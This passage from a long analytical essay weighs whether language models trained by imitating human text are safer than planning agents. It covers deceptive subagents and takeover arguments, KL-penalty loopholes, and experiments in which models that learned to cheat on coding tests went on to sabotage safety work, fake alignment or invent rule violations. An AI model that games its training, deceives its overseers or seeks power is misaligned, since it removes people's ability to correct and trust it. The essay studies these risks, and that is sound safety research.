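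The claim covers only extinction and total control by a faithful imitator. It doesn't cover misuse, since a faithful imitation of a skilled forger would be good at helping with forgery. It also doesn't cover models that developers train further, which include nearly every model the public uses. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as RL agents with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive base model. The argument about imitation applies to that base model when it is used without further training.

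### From watching to doing

*Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay by Byrnes, offers an explanation of why predicting text should pass on human restraint as well as grammar. Byrnes argues that next-token training turns observations directly into behaviour. If the training text continues with the letter "a", the update makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. Human brains don't work this way. Watching someone skateboard may improve your predictions of what you will see next, but it doesn't automatically give you the motor commands your own legs need to skateboard. Byrnes thinks people imitate others because they want to, and that they are selective about it. If someone you despise starts skateboarding, you may become less likely to start. A base model has no such preference and copies whatever the text contains.

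A model that imitates human text also reproduces the habits and norms that shaped the text. If people who write about finding a lost wallet usually say they returned it, the model will usually generate that ending too, without anyone writing a reward for honesty. Byrnes adds that niceness in internet text is seldom the first step of a ruthless scheme. The same should then be true of niceness in the model's output.

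Byrnes thinks that a planning agent, unlike a system that imitates people, would learn a great deal of "is" and no "ought" from watching them. It would learn what people do and want, but not that it should act the same way. Suppose an agent without social instincts sees a man called Ahmed wait in a queue for a few minutes and get ice cream, and nobody minds. The agent now knows that queueing is possible and leads to ice cream, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already wanted ice cream. It may also learn what Ahmed wants, but that would be just another fact about the world, as an animal's wants are to the hunter who kills it.

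Suppose both systems from the flight example receive records of 10,000 adults buying adult tickets. The language model becomes more likely to output an adult booking for an adult. The planning agent gets better at predicting which bookings a website will accept, and its search can use that knowledge to find the $150 child's ticket sooner.

Byrnes's contrast is between two sources of behaviour, so it wouldn't apply in full to every system that searches. A developer could restrict a planner to actions that people are likely to take, and it would then inherit some of their habits. Imitating text is also an imperfect way to acquire human norms. Byrnes notes that the training data include fiction and data dumps as well as ordinary human behaviour, and that a model may not generalise as a person would. His examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and death threats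 from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

### Could a predictor contain an agent?

Cohen and Hutter try to rebut six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous. Most of these arguments are that, although training favours good imitation, some part of the network might pursue its own goal and take control of the output. The arguments come from different people, but Cohen and Hutter restated each one as numbered steps in their own words.

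In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that to predict what a person will do, a system has to choose what to attend to and think about. Those choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals, he argued, are easiest to achieve by first taking control of humanity and then putting all available resources into the goal. The part of the system that directs attention would recognise this and take control.

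Cohen and Hutter think the word "most" claims too much, because accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. Their main objection is to the last step. They compare two models that the attention director might have of its own actions. In the narrow model, its choices affect only the computation that produces the next prediction. In the wide model, its choices also affect a physical computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the planet. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, since engineers design computers so that a calculation has no visible effect on the outside world until it finishes. (A calculation might make the hardware misbehave and leak some effect early, but that would have to happen by accident before the attention director had any reason to try it.)

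The wide model is more complicated than the narrow one, so by Occam's razor it starts with a lower probability. Suppose the extra part takes 30 bits to specify and each bit halves the probability. The wide model then starts about a billion times less likely than the narrow one, and no evidence changes that ratio.

Predicting people may require a detailed model of Earth, including the computer. Cohen and Hutter argue that choosing between actions requires more than such a model, because an agent needs predictions about actions it will not take, but a description of Earth includes only the actions it does take. Something extra has to specify how each hypothetical choice would change the state of one particular computer, and the planet's physics doesn't specify that.

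This is compatible with Cohen's argument about the box and the camera, even though he expects the agent there to take the more complicated model seriously. An RL agent that works in the real world has to learn how its actions affect objects such as cameras, so the camera model adds little complexity. An attention director never has to learn such effects, because in next-token training the next input is whatever the person actually wrote, however bad the model's last prediction was.

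The objection to the last step seems right for pure prediction, although nobody has measured how a trained network weighs such models against each other. Even if the attention director had the wide model, its short horizon would probably stop it from attempting a takeover, because a takeover can't improve a prediction that is due before the takeover could begin.

**Means-end reasoning.** Yudkowsky made a shorter argument on Twitter in 2023. He argued that if an imitator can simulate people working out how to reach a goal, it has that ability somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the subroutine with this ability then works out that the best way to achieve its goals is to gain control over humans, and it does so.

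Cohen and Hutter argue that finding a plan is different from carrying it out. A subroutine for means-end reasoning needs a goal, a list of available actions and some account of what each action does. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that can send emails and reach a bank account. The subroutine may produce an excellent plan, but no computers will be made until something sends the emails. Inside an imitator, the plan only feeds into a prediction of what a person would do. To act on its own, the subroutine would need its list of actions to include writing to the memory locations that hold its output, and simulating a human planner never requires that. Cohen and Hutter also point out that people plan a bit lazily, so a subroutine that planned with every resource it could obtain would predict them badly.

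The argument that imitating human text is safe works well for a model that only produces text for someone to read. In a language agent, the program around the model runs the commands the model writes, so the text leads to action. The agent's plan is still one that a person might have written, with a person's limits and scruples, so its safety depends on which person the model imitates. *Janus Simulators*, an essay on language models as simulators of characters, gives the example of training a future superintelligence to simulate Darth Vader. Even if the simulator itself has no harmful goals, such a character could do harm if it controlled the agent's tools.

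**Deceptive alignment.** Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and four co-authors described this possibility in 2019. Cohen and Hutter's version for imitators runs roughly as follows:

1. One network that would fit the training data simulates how a person might behave and outputs the result.
2. Another network would fit equally well, but contains a subagent with its own goal, and the subagent controls the output.
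3. The subagent correctly represents itself as part of a program on Earth. It also represents that training will change its parameters if it imitates badly, and that its outputs will affect the world after deployment.
4. It therefore imitates well throughout training, so that its parameters, and with them its goal, stay the same.
5. After deployment it takes control of humanity.

Hubinger and his co-authors said only that this might happen, and their examples were RL agents. Cohen and Hutter complain that people cite the work as if it were about imitators.

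They also reject the third step. A subagent could only arise in an imitator by helping it predict people, which requires the subagent to represent the current computation but not a world that continues after the next parameter update. The data also cont
ain no fact that identifies which part of the world the subagent "is", and existing planning algorithms work without any notion of which part of the world they are.

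Cohen and Hutter's case is weaker here than it was against the attention director. The internet contains a lot of text about how companies train and deploy language models, so a good predictor has to represent those facts, even if it never applies them to itself. The model is also less separate from the world than they assume. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* points out that much of the text GPT produces has some effect on internet text, which is also where its inputs come from. Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds* finds that language models lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results, but gives reasons why the loop may close. A model that trains on web pages written by its predecessors has some evidence about the effects of such outputs.

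Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the subagent could protect its parameters, as the fourth step requires. Some part of the network has to compute what a person would do. During training, the subagent's only job is to approve that part's answer every time, which they note requires no intelligence. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something simpler that always approves, and put the spare parameters to better use. The subagent can't prevent this, because it has only one workable choice and each update changes a huge number of parameters. If the two parts share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent to degrade anyway, just as a network trained to name the subjects of pictures and the artists of recordings would gradually get worse at naming artists if its developers stopped training it on recordings.

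This argument has a gap, because a parameter that doesn't affect the output during training gets no gradient from the loss, so a goal that stayed dormant until deployment might survive. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, might still remove it, as might changes to parameters it shares with the rest of the network. Cohen and Hutter admit that this part is "not a knockdown argument", since it depends on the architecture. Their best reply may be their simplest, that the subagent contributes nothing to accuracy. If so, there is little reason for next-token training to produce it in the first place.

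### A demon, a perfectionist and a doomed character

The other three arguments are less likely to worry people who train language models, although one now has some experimental evidence supporting it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in 2016 that a powerful predictor might give serious weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data. These beings would send accurate data for a while, then slip in well-timed "mistakes" that served their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world at random from all the worlds worth exploiting, so it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from such a world, without the beings. They add that if the hypothesis with the beings were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives too. Christiano thinks only that his argument is possibly correct for the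 systems people will build.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2019 that "do X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do X as a person would". An imitator that saw people doing X very well might learn the simpler rule, and then take over the world to make completely sure of X. But nobody in the training data has gone to such lengths, so even very diligent human work is easy to distinguish from optimal behaviour. Cohen and Hutter also point out that the network has to fit the whole dataset, and a rule that predicts optimal behaviour in a few contexts and ordinary human behaviour everywhere else is a clumsy way to do that.

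In a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, a model that imitates human text takes its recent text to be the origin story of a superintelligence, and continues it the way such stories usually go. Branwen considered the scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely. Cohen and Hutter think it is unlikely unless somebody sets up the story on purpose. Even then, the model would be imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world, even with an internet connection.

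In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a milder form of this idea by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. So what people write about AI does seem to affect how a text predictor behaves when it plays an AI, as nearly every chatbot must. Cohen and Hutter's point about authors still holds, since a bad score on a misalignment test is far from showing that a model could produce a working plan. But their main argument assumes that the model imitates people, and a model playing an AI imitates how people expect machines to behave.

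### Predictor or imitator?

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objects to the word "imitator" because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer picked 101 and 103 and multiplied them to get 10,403, but a model that reads from left to right sees 10,403 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT (the type of language model behind ChatGPT) to manage this with large primes. Similarly, when a text describes an experiment, the model has to predict a result that the writer only had to report.

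Yudkowsky argues that training rewards a model for predicting which errors a person will make, and that this doesn't make the model as error-prone as a person. He compares the model to an actress who knows you well enough to play you, mistakes included, without being prone to those mistakes. Because predicting what people will do is a different task from being a person, and a harder one, he would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking the way people do.

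Cohen and Hutter's main argument concerns a model's outputs, so it isn't undermined if the model is like an actress who stays in her role. But if a model's internal workings are nothing like a person's, its humanlike output in familiar contexts is weaker evidence about what it will output in strange ones. That is a serious reason for doubt, but not an argument that the model would try to take control. For that, the network would also need a goal beyond producing humanlike text, which brings back the attention director and the deceptive subagent.

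In a review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a reader objects that the title claims more than the post shows. The post shows that the training task is prediction, but this doesn't settle what kind of system training produces. Claims about reward have the same problem, as the example of the breeder's puppies showed. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models with people, who on one level also predict their next sensory input. No human brain predicts that input perfectly, and a network of limited size will also have to take shortcuts. The easiest way to predict a common arithmetic mistake, for example, may be to do the sum in the same mistaken way. For a lot of ordinary text, then, good prediction and imitation may involve much the same computation.

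Byrnes is not persuaded by Yudkowsky either. He is very pessimistic about AI, though by his own account less so than Yudkowsky. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says that imitators aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't. He grants that models can generalise in unhuman ways, but thinks explanations of what they do should start with imitation.

### What would people do with total power?

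A more basic problem with Cohen and Hutter's main argument is that no human has ever been able to take control of humanity. A perfect imitation of someone who had the chance would do whatever that person would have done, and there are no data on what that is. Some people would refuse, but it seems very unlikely that everyone would. The premise about extinction is much more likely to be true, because almost anyone who ended humanity would be killing their own family and friends.

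The argument is therefore stronger on extinction than on control, and weakest on smaller takeovers. Generals have seized countries many times, and the training text describes how they did it, so a system that staged a coup would still be accurately imitating some people. Seizing one country's power grid is also within the range of human ambition.

Coups are rare mostly because few people attempt them and fewer have the means. An imitator with roughly human abilities would face the same obstacles. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, says that imitating safe humans would have many of the safety benefits of predicting them, but that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. If so, some of the imitator's safety comes from its limited abilities rather than from good values.

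A developer can also run many copies of one model. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 person in 1,000 would accept total power if offered it. One imitator of a randomly chosen person would refuse 99.9% of the time. If 1,000 copies each received a separate offer and responded independently, the chance that at least one accepted would be about 63%. Real copies wouldn't respond independently because they would share the same network, so they could all refuse or all accept at once.

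Speed makes such a system even less comparable to a single human. Ten thousand copies running at 50 times human speed would do about 1,370 years of one person's thinking every day. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the computers used to train a model can also run many instances of it in parallel, and suggests that advanced AI systems may cooperate more easily than people do, partly because they can communicate so quickly. Large groups of people acting together have conquered continents, which no individual has done alone.

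However, each copy would still output what a person would, and people in large organisations argue, resign and report their colleagues. A faithful imitation of an office worker instructed to help seize the power grid would probably tell someone. It is harder to predict what the copies would do after several months of reading mostly each other's messages. By then, very little of their input would resemble anything a person had ever answered, and one copy's mistakes would become part of the others' input.

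## What changes when language models are trained by reinforcement?

Companies now train nearly all language models further by reinforcement learning, and the argument that imitation is safe doesn't cover those models. Their safety advantage over planning agents could be large if most of the restraint they picked up from human text survives this training, but they have no lasting advantage if a little of the training can undo that restraint.

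### What a KL penalty costs

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty won't reliably restrain a very capable optimiser if the reference model only predicts what people do.

Suppose a base model shows some behaviour in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. After training, it shows the behaviour every time, but otherwise writes as it did before. The divergence between the two models is

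$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{1}{0.001} = \ln 1000 \approx 6.9 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The model pays this once per conversation, when it commits to the behaviour. Over a conversation of 1,000 tokens it averages 0.007 nats per token, which looks like almost no change. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would cost only twice as much.

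Whether the behaviour is worth its cost depends on $\beta$, the weight on the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under the penalty is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the rare behaviour earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the best policy shows it in 13% of conversations when $\beta$ is 0.2 and in 96% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

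The rare behaviour may be something no person would ever do. A predictor has to give such behaviour some probability because its data can't rule it out, and next-token training barely penalises a small probability on something people never write. Suppose a trusted person never sends threats, and the base model gives a threat a probability of 0.1%. By the measure used in training, the base model is only 0.001 nats from the person. An agent that always sends threats is 6.9 nats from the base model and infinitely far from the person.

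Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour it has seen and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that fits the data, there is a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever brings nearly the maximum reward. As with the box and the camera, past data cannot distinguish the two. The second program is longer by $\Delta$ bits, which describe the event, the reward and a search for a good plan, so it keeps a share of about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's belief. An agent that waits for the event can then act like the second program with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ were 100, the total would be 69 nats over the rest of the agent's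 life, however long.

The bound doesn't depend on how decent the people were. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and this number provably falls extraordinarily slowly. The paper that proves the theorem compares this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

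No real network is an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the theorem shows only that a policy can earn high reward with a small KL penalty, not that ordinary training would find such a policy. Cohen and colleagues accept that real networks are not ideal, but think a failure in a perfectly careful reasoner should make us wary of the same failure in systems that are becoming more careful. They also show that constraining total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because the agent would raise the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if its reference model were a perfect copy of a trusted person. A KL penalty does at least rule out any action the reference model considers impossible, but language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero.

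### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. In each 256-token conversation, the agent wrote a teacher's lines and the base model wrote a student's. A second network scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and this score was the agent's reward. The usual penalty per token proved hard to tune. The agent ignored a small penalty once it found a good strategy, and it never learned anything under a large one. So the researchers capped the total for each conversation at either 10 or 20 nats.

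When the agent, playing a teacher, was allowed to diverge from the base model by 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and the student soon goes silent if the teacher does. The agent used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns, because after several blank lines the base model itself predicted more of them. It also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more turns and so more rewards. With 10 nats, it couldn't guarantee silence but used nearly all its budget to make silence more likely. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one 89% of the time and to the 10-nat one 85% of the time.

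A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to adopt any behaviour that the base model shows at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would repeatedly say nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" even once in that many conversations. If they are right, the agent moved further from real people than from the base model's imitation of them. The silences were no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low average divergence per token is little reassurance.

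The experiment was small, with three runs at the larger budget and three at the smaller, after the researchers discarded a fourth in which the agent had learned too little. The behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, was also rude but not dangerous. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can easily push a predictor into a simple pattern and keep it there. The researchers say they haven't confirmed another step in their argument, that plans with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple.

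### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using the help-seeking imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the reference model. They describe this as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0, the imitator uses 0, and the penalty then rules out that action for the agent. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the set includes the true model, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person.

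Someone has to be available to answer the requests for help. The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, even approximately, for a large language model. Several separately trained networks could perhaps serve as the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. The method would also block good ideas that no person would have had. Its inventors promise only "decently-superhuman performance".

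Many developers may not want even the ordinary KL penalty. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as optional in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Does competence cost niceness?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes divides a language model's behaviour into nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn treacherous given the chance, and everything else, such as incoherence or grumpiness. In his simple picture, the first is much more common than the second after pretraining, because that is the usual pattern in internet text. Training on human ratings then removes most of the incoherence and grumpiness, but doesn't change the ratio of lasting niceness to treachery, because raters can't tell the two apart.

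Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then selects for success by any available means, which Byrnes expects to increase the treacherous share. He describes a trade-off in which developers make models more competent but less nice. Fixing training tasks that a model can pass by cheating should reduce how much niceness is lost for a given gain in competence, but he doesn't know whether the loss could ever fall to zero.

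Suppose a model starts with 60 patterns of lasting niceness for every treacherous one, and each round of training multiplies a pattern's share by how often it succeeds. If the treacherous patterns succeed 10% more often, they outnumber the nice ones by about two to one after 50 rounds. If both succeed equally often, the ratio stays at 60 nice patterns to 1 treacherous one. How much training erodes niceness therefore depends on whether treachery succeeds more often in the training tasks, which developers partly control. Byrnes's evidence that it does is a general argument plus reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more. Other researchers have run controlled experiments since he wrote the essay.

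In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 saved versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think from different points in its later training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks from a 2025 paper by He and colleagues on whether RL makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. In one task, the model is in charge of a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend, and is asked whether it would consider subtle ways of dealing with them. Another language model judges whether the answer shows behaviour such as deception.

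| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise happened before RLVR began, and RLVR eventually more than reversed it. A larger model from the same family also ended lower, at 22.4%, down from 35.5% after fine-tuning. These results are evidence that RLVR does not always make a model more inclined to seek power. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a maths or coding task offers little incentive to gather resources or avoid being switched off.

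The percentages are not very reliable. At step 200, where the rate peaked, a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers. Answers also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so a model that had learned to reason at length might have reached the limit before it proposed anything. The comparison also starts from a fine-tuned model, so it can't show how far the model had already moved from pure imitation.

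### When cheating pays

Models behave worse when their training tasks reward cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Anthropic researchers that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to generally bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

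Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, along with hints about how to get round them, such as ending the program before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat were doing it almost every time by the end of training. They also behaved worse in situations unrelated to coding, while models that never learned to cheat didn't get worse in this way. In one of these situations, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation.

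Repairing the tasks so that cheating no longer worked prevented the problem. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, which researchers call inoculation prompting. Models trained with it still cheated, but scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. A likely explanation is that in human text, people who cheat often do other bad things, whereas people who exploit a loophole with permission are just doing what was asked. However, Jose and Stastny mention that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

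Researchers also tried to change models' view of cheating in advance, by training them on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find bugs. The models then expressed this view and defended it even in debate. But after learning to cheat, they had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. Asking a model about its values may therefore be a poor way to predict what further training will do to it.

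Fixes that work on standard tests can also leave the problem in place. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on ordinary helpful answers mixed with computer code that contained security flaws. Even when 90% of the examples were flawed code, the model gave bad answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code, a model trained on only 20% flawed code gave bad answers 22% of the time. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. A prompt that looked like the training prompt but meant the opposite sometimes brought out the bad behaviour. These experiments used fine-tuning on examples instead of RL. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own outputs, as it does in RL, but it didn't disappear.

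Emergent misalignment seems to depend on human text, from which the model would have learned to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing. A planning agent trained from scratch on a video game lacks that association, so learning to avoid losing by pausing the game forever gives it no reason to misbehave in other ways. Imitation therefore gives language models a reason to behave well, but also a way of going wrong that such an agent lacks. Imitation may also make the problem easier to fix, because a sentence of explanation can change what the model learns from cheating.

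### How much ability does reinforcement add?

Byrnes's case that today's language models are still fairly safe depends on how much of their ability comes from imitation, which he puts at 99%. In his made-up example, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after RLVR. If each doubling of that chance counts as one bit, imitation in pretraining supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%, and RLVR supplies about 5.

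Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues in support. They gave models a fixed number of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by RLVR did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version when both had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

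A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so repeated attempts can explain the effect. The correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one set and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

Other studies suggest that RL can do more than this. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had in training and could build expressions with structures they had never seen. They seem to have combined old skills in new ways. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that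 RL with a suitable curriculum can take reasoning beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues' claim is about the methods of early 2025, and they suggest that more training and longer interaction with an environment might overcome the limit.

Even if RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable, that could greatly increase takeover risk. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each has to work the first time. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the plan about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it about 36% of the time. Someone solving a maths problem can generate 128 answers and keep the best one, but an agent trying to get past a security team probably can't make repeated attempts.

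Byrnes's bits and Cohen and colleagues' nats also measure the same kind of thing. Going from 1% to 30%, as in Byrnes's example, takes a factor of 30, or 3.4 nats. The silent teacher had a budget of 20 nats, and even 10 were enough to make it noticeably worse. So training can add little to a model's abilities and still change its behaviour a lot. Even if RLVR accounts for only 5% of what a model can do, it could still determine which of its abilities the model uses.

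### Byrnes's either-or

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that language models have two possible futures. In the first, which he considers more likely, they keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and never get far beyond what people already know, and superintelligence comes from another kind of AI that searches for whatever works. In the second, somebody finds a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge. Byrnes thinks this would need the same kind of search, so it would bring back the ruthlessness he expects from planning agents. He expects a ruthless superintelligence either way unless someone makes a breakthrough in alignment.

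Several people objected in the discussion below the post. One commenter argued that humans invent things, so a good enough imitation of humans should too, and could keep human social instincts while doing so. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the process that changed him. He proposed testing this by putting millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and seeing whether they develop new sciences, as people have done since 30,000 BC. He thought the language models of early 2026 could not.

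He argued that to succeed, the models would have to keep updating their weights with new ideas, and would need a way to choose which ideas to keep. Mistakes would build up over the centuries if the models relied on their own judgment, but training them on what worked would gradually dilute everything they had learned from human text.

Another commenter suggested continuing to train the model's character throughout this process and letting it judge new lessons by the values it already had. People do something like this when they notice that a goal they are pursuing no longer matches what they care about. The commenter thought it more than 50% likely that AIs trained this way would stay nice, but was a bit less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes said that people who expect continual learning to work seldom explain where the training signal would come from, and that any signal strong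 enough to keep the process on track would eventually outweigh the niceness.

A third commenter proposed adding rewards from equally capable AIs that check for deception. Humans evolved under a similar pressure, since people who only pretend to care about their friends tend to get found out, and most of us did not become sociopaths. Byrnes answered that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works, including honesty while anyone is watching, so selection would at best be neutral between ruthless agents and those that really care. His answer assumes that the judges can't see what the agent is thinking. If they could, a ruthless agent would have to hide its thoughts as well as its actions, but training against such a check might teach it to do that.

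The either-or seems too simple because it ties together two separate quantities: how much training on results a language model needs to become superhuman, and how much it takes to wear away what the model learned from people. If becoming superhuman takes less training, a superhuman language model could keep much of its human character. But the silent teacher is slight evidence that the wearing away takes less, in which case a model could lose its restraint long before it became superintelligent.

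Byrnes said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model by RLVR alone, and got something that wasn't ruthless. He might also be confused if papers like Yue and colleagues' stopped appearing and RL instead produced results that had a probability of $10^{-100}$ under the base model, but the model still wasn't ruthless. That would be a shift of 230 nats, compared with 3.4 for RLVR in his example.

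## Can a planning agent be made safe through its objective?

LeCun thinks language models are unsafe however developers train them. Lifeboat Foundation's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* summarises a May 2026 interview in which he explained why he believes they are "intrinsically unsafe". One argument for this view is that training can't cover every question. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun points out that people can ask an infinite number of questions, while developers fine-tune a model on the common ones and leave out many rarer ones. He was explaining why models sometimes give nonsense answers, but the same argument applies to harmful ones. Even a 1,000-word vocabulary allows $10^{60}$ strings of 20 words. A model can generalise from the examples it has seen, but this doesn't guarantee that it will answer other questions safely.

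Yann LeCun wants AI that is safe "by design not by fine-tuning", as he put it in a February 2025 talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes. His objective-driven AI would search for actions that complete a task and check them against built-in guardrails every time it planned. If this worked, planning agents would be safer than language models, because the guardrails would apply even in situations nobody had anticipated during training.

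### A robot and a person in its path

In his 2024 design, LeCun added the guardrail costs to the task cost. In the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, describes the search as "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests a limit that the planner may not exceed:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} C_{\text{task}}(s_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{\text{guard}}(s_k) \le d \;\text{ for every step } k$$

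Here $d$ is the highest guardrail cost that the designers allow.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a box to a shelf, and someone is standing beside the direct route. The task cost is the number of seconds the trip takes. The guardrail cost is how far the robot enters a one-metre circle around the person, and its limit is zero.

| Route | Task cost | Closest distance to the person | Guardrail cost |
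|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0.2 m | 0.8 |
| Detour | 16 | 1.5 m | 0 |

If the planner adds the two costs, its choice depends on the guardrail's weight. With a weight of 5, the direct route costs 14 and the detour 16, so the robot brushes past the person. With a weight of 10, the direct route costs 18, so the robot takes the detour. But if the job becomes urgent and every second counts double, the direct route costs 28 and the detour 32, so the robot brushes past the person again. If the planner instead treats the guardrail as a limit, it rejects the direct route however urgent the job is.

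If someone blocks the detour, the robot has no permitted route and waits. But waiting can also break the limit, since the person might walk towards the robot. The designers need to decide what the robot should do when every option breaks the limit.

The robot can obey this rule in a warehouse it has never seen, as long as it correctly predicts where it and the person will be. A language model has no built-in component that must approve each action in this way.

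### What the guardrail can see

The robot doesn't have direct access to the distance in the table. The guardrail has to use the numbers produced by the robot's encoder and world model, so somebody has to find a way to identify people from those numbers, probably by training another network on labelled examples. If that network missed a person crouching behind a crate, the robot could run them over while staying within its limit according to its own model.

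LeCun's objection to language models applies here too, because there is also a long tail of scenes that nobody has labelled. His preferred world models might add to the difficulty. They predict an abstract representation of the future that leaves out details they can't predict, so a robot doesn't have to predict the movement of every leaf, but a guardrail can't use those missing details. LeCun told Manyika that animate objects are much harder to predict than inanimate ones, and the guardrail most needs to represent people. But training also pushes the representation to keep as much information as it can, so it would probably include whether a person is there, though it might not include whether the person has agreed to what the robot is doing.

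Another difficulty is that LeCun wants the guardrails to be immutable while the system adapts quickly. If one of the numbers in the robot's state tracks the distance to the nearest person, it might track something else after another month of learning, and the unchanged guardrail would then measure the wrong thing. Engineers could freeze the part of the world model that the guardrail reads, but this would make the system less adaptable.

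### Searching for mistakes
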